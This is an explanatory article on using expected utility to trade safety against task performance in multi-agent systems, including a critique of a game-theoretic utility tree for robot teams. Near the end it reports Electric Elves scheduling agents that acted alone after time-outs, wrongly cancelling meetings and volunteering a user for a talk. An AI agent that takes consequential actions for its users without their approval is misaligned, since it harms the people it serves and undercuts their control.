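# Weighing safety against task performance by expected utility in multi-agent systems

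## How a group of agents ranks behaviours by expected utility

Expected utility is a score for an action whose result is uncertain. To compute it, a decision-maker lists the action's possible outcomes, gives each a number for how good or bad it would be, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the products. The action with the highest total ranks first. Most textbook cases concern one person making one choice, but engineers also apply the method to groups, such as teams of robots, aircraft systems that have to avoid one another, and software assistants that share a job. The hard choice in such groups is often between a behaviour that gets more of the job done and one that is less likely to hurt somebody, and expected utility puts the two on a common scale.

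The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines an agent as an entity, usually a person, capable of deliberation and action. Engineers use the word for robots, programs and language models as well. The actions or plans that an agent or group is choosing between are its candidate behaviours. For a candidate behaviour *a*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the formula

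$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P_a(o)\,U(o)$$

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, $P_a(o)$ is the probability of *o* if the agent chooses *a*, and $U(o)$ is the utility of *o*, meaning the number for how good it is.

The same entry gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it is worth 5 in any weather, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4, so the walker should take it. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker still likes the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it has 4, so the walker should leave it. The best choice therefore depends on how much better one outcome is than another, as well as on their order.

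One way to find those sizes is to ask about gambles. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as attractive as a ticket with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility is then three-quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer.

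### Three ways to count a risk

Three rescue robots outside a collapsed building have to settle on a plan. A successful rescue is worth 100 and an injury to a bystander costs 1,000. (The figures are illustrative.)

| Plan | Chance of success | Chance of injury | Expected utility, injury costs 1,000 | Expected utility, injury costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.02 | 70 | 80 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.005 | 75 | 77.5 |
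| C | 0.5 | 0.001 | 49 | 49.5 |

The 1,000 is a safety penalty, the amount by which a harmful outcome lowers utility. A weighted sum multiplies the penalty by the probability of harm and subtracts the result from the expected value of doing the task. This gives 90 − 20 = 70 for plan A, 80 − 5 = 75 for plan B, and 50 − 1 = 49 for plan C, so the robots choose B. If the penalty for an injury is 500 instead, they choose A. A and B tie when the penalty is about 667, and C ranks first only when it exceeds 7,500. A penalty of 1,000 means that whoever set it would accept one injury in exchange for ten rescues, a judgement that looks much less contentious when it appears in a settings file as "injury weight: 1,000".

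A safety limit, by contrast, rules out every plan above a fixed level of risk and ranks the rest by task performance, which is how well the group does the job apart from any harm. With a limit of 0.02, all three plans pass, though A only just does, and the robots choose A because it succeeds most often. With a limit of 0.01, they choose B. This method doesn't require anyone to decide how much an injury counts against a rescue, but someone must choose the limit, and being safer than the limit doesn't improve a plan's rank. Designers can also set thresholds on other quantities. In *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (2025), a plan for a mixed team of people and robots is feasible only if its probability of success reaches a set minimum, and the planner then looks for low cost and high success among the feasible plans.

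Under strict priority, the robots compare the plans on safety first and consider performance only to break a tie. They choose C because its chance of injury, 0.001, is the lowest, and its 50% failure rate does not affect the choice. Computer scientists call this lexicographic ordering, because words in a dictionary are sorted by their first letter, then by their second. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents learning algorithms in which the agent maximises one reward signal, and maximises a second only as far as the first allows.

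Strict priority can favour a plan D in which the robots stay outside and do nothing. If only injuries to bystanders count as harm, D has zero risk and wins. The designer can fix this by also counting harm to the people left in the building, but the first comparison then includes much of the trade-off that strict priority was meant to avoid. Estimated probabilities also rarely tie exactly, so performance may almost never affect the choice. One remedy is to allow some slack in each objective, an approach that Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) credit to Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. With a slack of 0.005 on the chance of injury, B counts as tied with C on safety and wins on success.

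Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman also compare the three rules on a robot that must reach a target beyond a danger zone. The robot takes a shorter path through part of the zone under a weighted sum, but goes around the zone under strict priority. A safety limit can produce either path, depending on its value, and a limit of zero produces the detour.

For the three plans above, a weighted sum can give the same choice as strict priority, because any injury penalty over 7,500 makes the robots choose C. But if the penalty is 10,000 and a rescue turns out to be worth 1,000 instead of 100, the robots choose B again. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) contains a general result of this kind for a single decision between permitted and forbidden actions. If there is a limit on how much an agent can value its options, a large enough penalty keeps it to the permitted ones, but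 no fixed penalty does so without that limit.

The deeper reason lies in the theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. They showed that an agent's preferences fit the expected-utility formula, with one number per outcome, exactly when they satisfy four conditions:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: if it ranks *p* at least as high as *q*, and *q* at least as high as *r*, it ranks *p* at least as high as *r*.
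- Independence: mixing the same third gamble into two others, in the same proportion, does not change their order.
- Continuity: if *q* lies between *p* and *r*, some mixture of *p* and *r* is exactly as good as *q*.

Giving safety strict priority breaks continuity. At a safety cost of 1,000, a one-in-eleven chance of injury combined with a ten-in-eleven chance of rescue is as good as nothing happening. An agent that puts safety strictly first would turn down that gamble however small the chance of injury. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences without continuity still have expected utilities, but each utility is then a list of numbers, which the agent compares from the first entry to the last.

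Safety limits depart further from the theorem. Shakerinava and colleagues note that they violate independence as well as continuity, and that the best policy under a limit may have to be random. If the limit of 0.01 in the rescue example applies to average risk, the robots do best by choosing randomly, with a one-in-three chance of picking plan A and otherwise picking B. This brings the risk to exactly 0.01 and raises success to 0.833, from 0.8 with B alone. People may not want rescue robots to make random choices that affect a bystander's safety.

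Simulations give some idea of the rules' drawbacks in practice. In *PA-SaR*, Dimša, Grouev and colleagues (2026) simulated robots that search burning buildings for victims. They trained a controller on a weighted sum that added points for finding victims and covering ground and deducted them for collisions. An early version also deducted points for exposure to fire and dangerous ground, and the robot became inactive, as in plan D. The final version averaged 117.7 collisions per run over 250 test maps, despite the deductions. The researchers then added a hard check that replaced moves that looked unsafe with moves from a backup planner. Collisions fell to zero, and the share of runs in which the robot found every victim fell from 43% to 30%. A better-trained controller might have collided less on the same reward, but the results show that a penalty in the reward doesn't guarantee that a robot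 will avoid what is penalised.

A second experiment, with one robot on 500 maps, varied how cautious the hard limits were:

| Planner | Runs that found every victim | Runs that did so without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Checks only the cell the robot means to enter | 97.2% | 50.2% |
| Also checks every cell it could slip into | 35.0% | 34.4% |
| Checks for slips only where it estimates that one is possible | 81.6% | 81.2% |

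The most cautious planner finished barely a third of its runs, though it almost never collided on those. It completed fewer collision-free searches than the planner with no margin. The planner that was cautious only on risky ground did far better than either.

### Combining the members' utilities

The rescue plans had one utility for the whole team, which is reasonable when all the robots work for the same owner. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020) call this team utility in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*. They distinguish it from individual utility, where each agent pursues its own agenda, and from social choice, where someone wants the best overall result for agents whose utilities differ.

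In the social-choice case, somebody has to decide how to combine the members' payoffs. Suppose three agents must choose between a plan that pays (6, 6, 0) and one that pays (3, 3, 3). The first plan has the higher sum, 12 to 9, but the second is better for the worst-off member, 3 to 0, and has the higher product, 27 to 0. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the worst-off and product rules along with a compromise, the generalised Gini function, which is a weighted average that gives the largest weight to whoever has least. On these payoffs, the compromise favours the unequal plan as long as the worst-off member's weight is below one half. The mathematics doesn't determine which rule is right. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) makes the same point from welfare economics, where choosing any particular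 form requires a value judgment.

Some designers deliberately give agents unequal weights. In *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism* (2026), each robot has a number representing its value or vulnerability, and less valuable robots give extra weight to the utilities of more valuable ones.

Adding utilities also assumes that a unit means the same for every member. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, preferences over gambles can't establish this, because two people may rank every gamble identically while one finds the options wonderful or dreadful and the other finds them all mildly disappointing. Multiplying the third agent's payoffs by three changes none of its own preferences, but the sums become 12 and 15, so the equal plan now wins by sum as well. This is a smaller problem for robots with a single designer,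 who can put every number on the same scale. Dimša and colleagues do so in their multi-robot trials, where a supervisor scores each pairing of a robot with a task. The score is a reward for the type of task times the robot's suitability for it, minus the distance to the target, minus a penalty for targets close to ground that other robots are already covering. The penalty is a simple teamwork value, a number for what an action adds to the group's result through coordination, information or help to others.

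When payoffs depend on chance, a designer using the worst-off rule has to say whether to average over chance before or after finding the lowest payoff. Suppose a fair coin decides whether two agents receive payoffs of (6, 0) or (0, 6). Each agent expects 3, so the lowest expected payoff is 3. But one agent gets nothing on every flip, so the average lowest payoff is 0. The order makes no difference if the designer sums the payoffs instead, since the expected total is 6 either way.

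### Many steps and several deciders

A rescue takes many decisions, and each one changes what is possible next. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which has states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of moving between states after each action, and a reward for each move. Most versions also have a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses a corridor of three cells. A step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was, reaching the last cell gives a reward of 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. From the middle cell, the value *V* of heading for the end satisfies *V* = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × *V*, because after a slip the agent faces the same problem one step later. That gives *V* = 0.976, and the first cell is worth 0.857. These values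 are also expected utilities, but of a whole course of action rather than a single act.

When several agents each choose for themselves, the probabilities in the formula depend on what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. It isn't necessarily good for the group. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Each agent gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Mutual cooperation would raise the total from 2 to 6 and also be better for the worst-off agent. Garrido-Merchán points out that a designer who asks for equilibrium implicitly accepts the lower total.

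### What a ranking needs

Every ranking in this family needs four inputs:

- the outcomes that could follow from each candidate behaviour;
- a value for each outcome, including any safety cost and the rule for combining members;
- a probability for each outcome;
- a model of what the other agents will do.

*From Task Allocation to Risk Clearing* (2026) proposes a system that makes most of these explicit. Each agent, human or machine, submits its options for a task, with a predicted outcome for each. A central clearinghouse weighs expected mission utility against a measure of risk, and an operator can increase the weight on risk in a disaster. The clearinghouse can also use the agents' records to favour those whose predictions have been accurate, or to require wider safety margins from those that have been overconfident.

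Such checks matter because the probabilities are usually estimates. Yang (2023), in *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics*, lists sensor noise and changes in the environment among the reasons robots misjudge the utility of their own actions. In the rescue example, an error of just over half a percentage point in plan A's chance of injury is enough to change the choice. Members of a group may also assign different probabilities to the same event, which leaves no single set of numbers to put into the formula.

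An agent's model of the other agents can by itself determine how it ranks behaviours. In the stag hunt, another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two hunters who hunt a stag together get 4 each, a hunter who tries it alone gets 1, and a hunter who goes after hare gets 3 regardless. If the partner joins the stag hunt with probability *p*, hunting stag has an expected utility of 1 + 3*p*, which is higher than that of hunting hare only when *p* is above two-thirds. The hunter can't work out *p* from the payoffs alone. Rădulescu and colleagues suggest that other agents' utility functions may be the best clue to what they will do, but an agent would then have to estimate those functions as well.

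## A robot team that scores safety, capability and teamwork

Yang and Parasuraman (2023), in *A Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Decision-Making for Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, specify outcomes, values, probabilities and a model of the opponents for a team of robots that has to get past them. Their agent needs hierarchy scores each robot on five levels, from safety up to learning. Their Game-theoretic Utility Tree turns such scores into a decision for the whole team. They tested the tree in a computer game and then on a testbed for small robots. In the game, explorers try to reach a treasure while stronger opponents called aliens block the way.

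### The five levels

The hierarchy is modelled on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's pyramid of human needs. From the bottom up, the levels are:

- Safety: features such as collision detection and fault detection, which protect the robot, people and friendly agents.
- Basic: energy and communication, which keep the robot running.
- Capability: the robot's health, its computing power and what it can physically do.
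- Teaming: what the robot contributes to the team, which is a teamwork value.
- Learning: skills that the robot acquires, for example by trial and error.

The safety score of agent *j* is

$$N_{s_j} = \sum_i S_i \, P(S_i \mid X_j, T)$$

where $S_i$ is the value of safety feature *i*, *T* is the task, and $X_j$ is everything the agent perceives or hears from other agents. This is the expected-utility formula with features in place of outcomes. The basic score has the same form, but its probabilities also depend on the safety score:

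$$N_{b_j} = \sum_i B_i \, P(B_i \mid X_j, T, N_{s_j})$$

Each higher level depends in the same way on the level just below it. Suppose a robot has a clear path, worth 10, with probability 0.9, and a working fault detector, worth 5, with probability 0.8. Its safety score is 9 + 4 = 13. If enough battery to finish the job is worth 8, and a robot with that safety score has enough with probability 0.75, its basic score is 6. A robot in more danger might need detours, which would lower the 0.75. (The figures are illustrative.)

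Yang and Parasuraman write that an agent considers its basic needs only after satisfying its safety needs, but their formulas contain no threshold at which a need counts as satisfied. A robot with a terrible safety score still gets a basic score, only with different probabilities. The original version of the idea, in Yang's *Hierarchical Needs Based Self-Adaptive Framework For Cooperative Multi-Robot System* (2020), came close to strict priority. In that version, a robot that cannot meet a low-level need changes its behaviour until it can, for example by recharging before it finishes a task, and robots with conflicting plans use a priority queue to decide which goes first. *Needs-driven Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Cooperation in Rescue Missions* (2020) also puts human safety at the lowest level, as something like a reflex.

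To get from individual robots to a team, Yang and Parasuraman add the members' scores. If the team plays strategy *g* and the opponents play *k*, the team's payoff is

$$u_{gk} = \sum_j N_j(g, k)$$

with one such number for every pair of strategies.

Yang and Parasuraman define an adversary as an agent whose presence increases another agent's needs, so a higher number is worse, but their payoff table treats the same quantity as a utility for the team to maximise. Anyone programming the system would have to decide for each feature whether a higher number is better or worse. In the game, they avoided the problem by using three simpler quantities: the chance of winning, energy and health.

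### Three small games instead of one large one

The explorers build their behaviour in three steps. Each step is a small game with its own payoff table.

| Step | Explorers' options | Aliens' options | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What to do | Attack or defend | Attack or defend | Win probability |
| 2. Whom to face | The nearest alien, the weakest or the strongest | The same three kinds of target | Energy |
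| 3. How to group | One, two or three groups | Act independently or follow neighbours | Health |

At each step the program treats the game as zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses, and looks for a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the explorers' chances of winning are as follows (again, illustrative figures):

| | Aliens attack | Aliens defend |
|---|---|---|
| Explorers attack | 0.4 | 0.9 |
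| Explorers defend | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Explorers who defend get at least 0.5, while explorers who attack may get only 0.4. Defending against an alien attack is also an equilibrium, because the explorers would drop to 0.4 if they switched and rise to 0.6 if the aliens did. So the explorers defend and move on to the second table. Some tables have no single equilibrium cell, and then the equilibrium is a random mixture of strategies.

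The equilibrium calculation assumes that opponents respond well to the explorers' strategy, but in the main experiments the aliens acted at random and did not cooperate. In the example, against aliens who attack half the time, attacking wins with probability 0.65 and defending with probability 0.55. Ordinary expected utility would have been the better guide against these aliens, because the equilibrium strategy gives up some chance of winning to guard against skilled opponents.

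The win probabilities themselves come from a formula:

$$W = a\left(\frac{t_e}{t_a}\right)^{m/n}$$

where $t_e$ and $t_a$ are the average energy levels of explorers and aliens, *n* and *m* are their numbers, and *a* is a coefficient. This behaves strangely. If both sides have equal energy, the fraction is 1 and *W* equals *a* however many aliens there are. If the explorers have a quarter more energy than the aliens, *W* is 1.25*a* when the sides are equal in number and about 1.40*a* when 20 explorers face 30 aliens, so extra opponents improve the estimated odds. The earlier version by Yang and Parasuraman (2020), in *A Game-theoretic Utility Network for Cooperative Multi-Agent Decisions in Adversarial Environments*, looks sounder. It compares the two sides' attacking and defending abilities, and has the coefficient inside the power, where it can keep the base below 1. More aliens then always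 lower the odds. The 2023 formula may just be a careless simplification, and it isn't clear which one the simulations used. Neither has a term for attacking or defending as such, so the four cells of the first table must differ through the strengths that the program enters for each.

The other two payoffs are for energy and health. The energy formula contains an integral over a normal distribution, but it simplifies to a constant plus a multiple of (*n* − *m*) × *d*, where *d* is the average distance between the two sides. The health payoff compares the damage that each side's attacks are likely to do. It models the number of attacks with a Poisson distribution, which is standard for counts of events.

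Splitting the decision into three tables saves work. The explorers have 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 complete strategies and the aliens have 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, so a single table for the whole game would have 216 entries. The three tables the team uses have only 4 + 9 + 6 = 19 entries.

### Twenty explorers against thirty aliens

Yang and Parasuraman built the game in Unity, a commercial game engine. Each alien attack removes 0.15% of an explorer's full health, and each explorer attack removes 0.05% of an alien's, so an explorer can take about 667 hits and an alien 2,000. The explorers win by reaching the treasure. The experiment had ten trials for each combination of three match-ups and four methods.

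In the first method, explorers used the tree without communicating. In the second, which Yang and Parasuraman label QMIX after a learning algorithm, explorers followed a greedy rule and shared information with teammates in view. In the third, they used the tree and again shared information only with teammates in view. In the fourth, they used the tree and every explorer could communicate with the whole team.

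| Method | 20 explorers, 30 aliens | 25 and 25 | 30 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, no communication | 40% | 90% | 100% |
| Greedy rule, local communication | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Tree, local communication | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Tree, full communication | 70% | 100% | 100% |

Yang and Parasuraman conclude that the tree helps a team do harder tasks at lower cost. The two middle rows of the table give the cleanest comparison, because the explorers had the same information and differed only in how they decided, and the results in those rows are identical. The extra wins came in the last row, where every explorer could talk to every other, but the experiment had no greedy team with full communication for comparison. The results are therefore some evidence that communication helps, but they give no reason to think that the tree wins more often than the greedy rule.

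Even the communication result is weak, because win rates of 70% and 50% mean seven and five wins in ten trials. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives a p-value of 0.65 for that difference, and researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they treat a difference as more than luck. Comparing seven wins with the non-communicating team's four gives 0.37. Seven wins in ten are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Distinguishing a true 50% win rate from a true 70% with reasonable reliability would take over 90 trials per method. Yang and Parasuraman had a practical reason to stop at ten. They report in the 2020 version that one trial took 40 to 50 minutes on a laptop, so 90 trials would have taken nearly three days per method. That version contains the same win rates, so the 2023 figures are not from a second run of the experiment.

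The 2023 baseline labelled QMIX also lacks the trained networks used in the actual algorithm. In QMIX, each agent has a neural network that estimates the value of its actions, and a "mixing" network combines these estimates into a value for the team. These networks are trained over many games. Yang (2024) explains in *Innate-Values-driven Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Multi-Agent Cognitive Modeling* that the main restriction on the mixing network is that its weights cannot be negative, so raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. In the baseline, each explorer counts the explorers and aliens it can see, calculates a win rate from the counts, and attacks or defends against the alien with the least health. According to a footnote, the comparison covers only the decision-making part of QMIX, which leaves open how a trained QMIX team would have done.

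### Four explorers against three on the robot testbed

The second set of experiments used the Robotarium, a testbed where researchers can remotely run programs on up to 20 small robots in a 3.2 by 2 metre arena. The tree had only two steps here. The team chose to attack or defend, then picked a triangle or diamond formation according to health. A lone explorer chose between changing speed and changing direction.

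The rivals were a rule with random rewards and a greedy rule that multiplied each strategy's win utility by its health utility and took the highest product. The greedy rule therefore weighed safety and task performance in a single step. With four explorers against three aliens, each of which started with half as much health again as an explorer, ten trials per method gave these results:

| Method | Wins | Explorers lost, on average |
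|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 2.8 |
| Greedy | 90% | 2.0 |
| Tree | 100% | None |

All the figures come from the Robotarium's simulator, and the percentages are based on ten trials. Yang and Parasuraman also ran each scenario on the physical robots to show that the method works on hardware.

The tree and the greedy rule differ by only one win, which is too small a difference to favor either. But the greedy team lost half its robots on average while the tree team lost none, and a difference of that size over ten rounds is hard to attribute to chance. This is the paper's best evidence for the tree, though it counts only against one way of combining winning with health, which is to multiply their utilities. In a product, a 10% fall in the win utility always cancels the same proportional rise in the health utility. A weighted sum with a high safety penalty might have kept more robots alive.

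The methods differed less in the smaller scenarios. With one explorer against one alien, every method won every time. Against two aliens, only the random rule failed, and only once. Yang and Parasuraman acknowledge that the tree was not consistently better than the greedy rule in these cases, and suggest that two steps are too few to give the tree much advantage.

### When the team has to guess its opponents' strength

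In the trials described so far, an explorer that saw an alien also knew how much energy the alien had. Yang and Parasuraman then hid this information, so the explorers had to estimate an alien's remaining energy, and the energy it used in each attack, from observable losses of health. Of the two predictors, one used a straight-line formula and the other added a squared term.

| Explorers and aliens | Full information | Linear prediction | Polynomial prediction |
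|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 30 | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| 20 and 25 | 90% | 50% | 40% |
| 25 and 25 | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| 25 and 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 and 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 and 25, with obstacles | 100% | 70% | 60% |

No single row is strong evidence, and the fall from 70% to 30% has a p-value of 0.18. But both predictors did worse in every row except the two where the explorers outnumbered the aliens. Over the five match-ups without obstacles, total wins fell from 46 in 50 to 37 with one predictor and 35 with the other. That pattern is much more convincing than the comparison between methods, and it fits how the tree works. The first step depends on the win probability, which is calculated using the aliens' energy. A bad estimate of that energy can therefore commit the team to attacking when it should defend, and the later steps can't correct this because they only choose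 a target and a grouping for the attack.

The size of the drop may not carry over to other predictors. Both formulas include random noise with a standard deviation of 1, while an alien actually uses 0.03% energy per attack. If the program added noise on that scale, it would have obscured the quantity the explorers were trying to estimate. Yang and Parasuraman say the linear predictor did slightly better because the game's energy and health calculations have no nonlinear factors. A team facing real opponents would not know in advance which formula matched those opponents.

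The row with obstacles added two mountains, but its aliens also followed the greedy rule instead of acting at random, so comparing it with the open-ground row for 25 against 25 doesn't isolate the effect of either change. The fall from 100% to 70% or 60% within the obstacle row is a fair comparison, because only the explorers' information differed.

Yang and Parasuraman also report the health that the team lost per win. For 20 explorers against 30 aliens, it rises from 2,650 points with full information to 6,307 with linear prediction. Both figures exceed the 2,000 points that 20 explorers with 100 points each can lose in a round, so they seem to be the health lost in all ten rounds divided by the number of wins. Multiplying them by the win rate gives the loss per round, which is about 1,855 points with full information and 1,892 with prediction. The team therefore lost nearly the same amount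 of health per round in both cases, and the loss per win rose mainly because the team won less often with prediction.

The fully informed team lost most of its health even when it won. If it lost every point in its three defeats, it must still have lost an average of about 1,790 points, or 90% of its health, across its seven wins. With 25 on each side, explorers with full information won all ten rounds but lost 71% of their health on average, which a designer looking only at the win rate would miss.

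### Safety first, and safety last

The explorers consider health only in the third step, after they have decided whether to fight and whom. Yang and Parasuraman say this step makes the decision "safety-aware", because safety has the highest priority in the hierarchy. Suppose attacking wins with probability 0.70 and defending with 0.65, and the best grouping loses 60% of the team's health in an attack and 10% in defence. The explorers attack, because the first table contains only the probabilities of winning. They then use health to choose whether to attack in one group, two or three, which can reduce how much health they lose but can't change the decision to attack.

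A tree of this kind would choose plan A from the previous section's rescue plans at the first step, because plan A succeeds most often. It would use the risk to the bystander only to arrange the robots on the way in, so its order of decisions is close to the reverse of strict priority.

In the explorers' game, the order does less harm than it could because explorers lose health when they lose fights, so the chance of winning is partly a measure of safety. Yang and Parasuraman give an example in which the greedy rule has the explorers attack a lone alien while the tree has them defend, and the team using the tree lost no robots on the testbed. But the chance of winning doesn't reflect the safety of people whose injury wouldn't affect the mission, and the game included no such people. The hierarchy's safety level is supposed to protect humans, but the experiments measured only damage to the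 explorers.

They also measured only part of the five-level hierarchy. The 2023 description puts a robot's health under capability, but the tree uses health to measure safety. Win probability serves as the measure of teaming. In an appendix to the 2020 version, Yang and Parasuraman say they implemented only the safety and basic levels, as health and energy, and left out capability and teaming. The feature values and conditional probabilities in the five formulas therefore remain mostly untested.

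A designer could keep the tree but exclude unsafe options outright. For each option at the first step, the program would calculate the smallest health loss the team could achieve through its choice of target and grouping. It would then exclude any option whose loss exceeded a safety limit. In the example, a limit of 30% would rule out the attack. However, the program would have to solve the lower tables before the upper one, including tables for options the team may never use, so the tree would save less computation than intended.

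### Does solving each step solve the whole?

The stated aim of the tree is to find the team strategy $s_e$ that maximises

$$W(s_e) - \sum_i C_i$$

where *W* is the chance of success and $C_i$ is explorer *i*'s cost. This is a weighted sum, and it needs an exchange rate. A probability cannot exceed 1, while the costs in the experiments run into the thousands of points, so subtracting one from the other as they stand would make the chance of winning irrelevant. Yang and Parasuraman don't give a rate. The tree gets by without one because each table contains only one kind of quantity, so nobody has to decide how much health a win is worth.

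They nevertheless offer a proof that the tree finds an optimal strategy for this aim. They first cite John Nash's existence theorem, which guarantees that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, so each step of the tree has one. They then multiply the probabilities along the steps, note that none is zero, and conclude that the combined strategy is optimal.

The second stage of the proof doesn't work, because a probability above zero means only that the team can reach a given combination of choices, not that the combination is good. In the attack example, with health loss counted as a fraction, attacking scores 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10 and defending scores 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55, but the tree selects the attack. As it stands, the proof shows only that the program will always return an answer. It also doesn't establish the theorem's "dominant" series of strategies. A dominant strategy is best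 whatever the opponents do, and many games with an equilibrium, such as rock, paper, scissors, have none. The argument could be repaired by assuming that the best target and grouping lower the score by the same amount whatever the team chooses in the first step, or by including the value of the later steps in the first table.

An approximate answer might still be useful if the exact one were too hard to compute. Yang and Parasuraman argue that the tree is efficient by citing a bound on the time needed to approximate an equilibrium in general games, which grows very quickly with the size of the game. Zero-sum games between two sides are much easier, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, solves them efficiently. A laptop could solve the full table of 216 entries almost instantly. Filling in the table would be harder, since each entry would have to combine winning, energy and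 health. The time saved by the tree could matter much more for games with thousands of strategies.

*Offline Nash Solvers Meet Online Tree Search in Multi-Agent Games on Graphs* (2026) also splits up a team game, but is more cautious about the result. It divides the agents themselves, breaking a large contest into one-against-one and two-against-one games. A program computes the equilibrium values of the small games beforehand, adds them up to estimate the value of the whole contest, and repeats the division at every time step. The paper presents the total as an approximation and notes that the approach has limited ability to capture coordination across the team.

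### Letting the agents learn what they value

Several later papers built on the tree. *Game-theoretic Utility Tree for Multi-Robot Cooperative Pursuit Strategy* (2022) applied it to robots that chase a target. *Bayesian Soft Actor-Critic* (2022) applied the idea of breaking a strategy into simpler actions to reinforcement learning, with the joints of a robot dog as one example.

The biggest change came in 2024, when Yang replaced the fixed order of needs with weights that an agent learns. In Yang (2024), in *Innate-Values-driven Reinforcement Learning Based Cognitive Modeling*, the reward at each moment is a weighted sum

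$$R = \sum_k n_k u_k$$

where $u_k$ is the utility for one category of need and $n_k$ is its weight. Yang tested this in four scenarios of VizDoom, a research platform based on the video game Doom. The categories were health, ammunition, progress on the task and enemies killed, and each began with a weight of 0.25.

In one of Yang's two versions, the weights on health, ammunition and task progress fell to roughly zero in three of the four scenarios, and the weight on kills rose to about one. In the fourth, where the agent had to run down a corridor and fetch a vest, the weights settled near 0.6 for the vest and 0.4 for kills, which again left almost nothing for health. The other version's weights stayed in a narrow range near their starting values in two of the scenarios. Yang compares the first version's agent to a brave human hero and reasons that an agent that eliminates every threat will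 also survive, which may be right in Doom.

The arithmetic suggests a less flattering explanation. If the weights must add up to one and the agent can choose them to maximize its reward, it does best by putting all the weight on the category with the highest utility. Kills earn points while health mostly goes down, so this would tend to favor kills over health. Yang equates the weighted sum with expected utility, treating the weights as probabilities, so letting the agent choose them is like letting it assume the best outcome will happen.

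Yang's version for teams, tested in the strategy game StarCraft, combines the members' learned values either by adding them or with a mixing network like QMIX's. The mixing version won most often when seven close-combat units faced 32 exploding ones. With three marines on each side, neither version stood out much from the other algorithms. Yang suspects that the design of the utilities was the reason, since training proved sensitive to it. A designer could make such a team keep taking damage into account by setting a minimum weight on health, but would have to choose that minimum.

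## Office scheduling agents that weigh mistakes against delay

Unlike Yang and Parasuraman's robots, which faced opponents programmed by the researchers, the software agents in Electric Elves dealt with real colleagues at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. From June 2000, each member of a research group there had an agent named Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant, which could move the person's meetings, offer them as a speaker and order their lunch. The harms were minor, such as a wrongly cancelled meeting or people waiting for someone who wasn't coming. But the agents made thousands of these decisions, and the designers had to put numbers on how bad a mistake was compared with a delay.

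*Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes how a Friday agent tracked its user through a calendar, a GPS receiver, infrared signals inside the building and activity on the user's computer. If the user seemed unlikely to reach a meeting on time, Friday sent a message asking whether to cancel it, delay it or let the others start. Users generally knew better than their agents whether they would turn up, but they didn't always answer.

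### Learned rules and a five-minute time-out

The first version of Friday learned from examples. When a decision came up, it recorded a dozen facts about the situation, asked the user what to do, and asked whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning program, C4.5, turned the answers into two decision trees, which are branching series of questions. One tree chose an action, and the other determined whether to ask the user first.

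Early tests were promising, according to Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*. But a Friday that had learned to ask would wait indefinitely for a reply while the other attendees sat in the meeting room. The designers therefore added a time-out, so that after five minutes without an answer Friday acted on its own. When they ran this version around the clock, it produced four failures:

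- Tambe's Friday wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Pynadath's Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time-out forced it to choose.
- One Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he didn't want to give, after another bad generalisation and another time-out.

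In three of these cases, an agent acted alone when a mistake would have serious consequences. The trees predicted what the user would probably want but included no measure of how bad a mistake would be, so the agents treated the division director's meeting no more carefully than a chat over coffee. The 50 delays had a different cause. Friday correctly applied a rule it had learned, and any one of the delays may have been sensible, but the rule ignored the nuisance to everybody else as the delays added up to about four hours. Scerri and colleagues think C4.5 might eventually have learned to handle all this, but only with a very large amount of training data.

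### The expected utility of asking first

In the replacement, the candidate behaviours were whole sequences of hand-overs, which Scerri and colleagues call transfer-of-control strategies. One strategy is to ask the user and then act alone if no answer comes. Another is to ask, delay the meeting, keep waiting, and only then act alone. Each strategy has an expected utility, which depends on four things:

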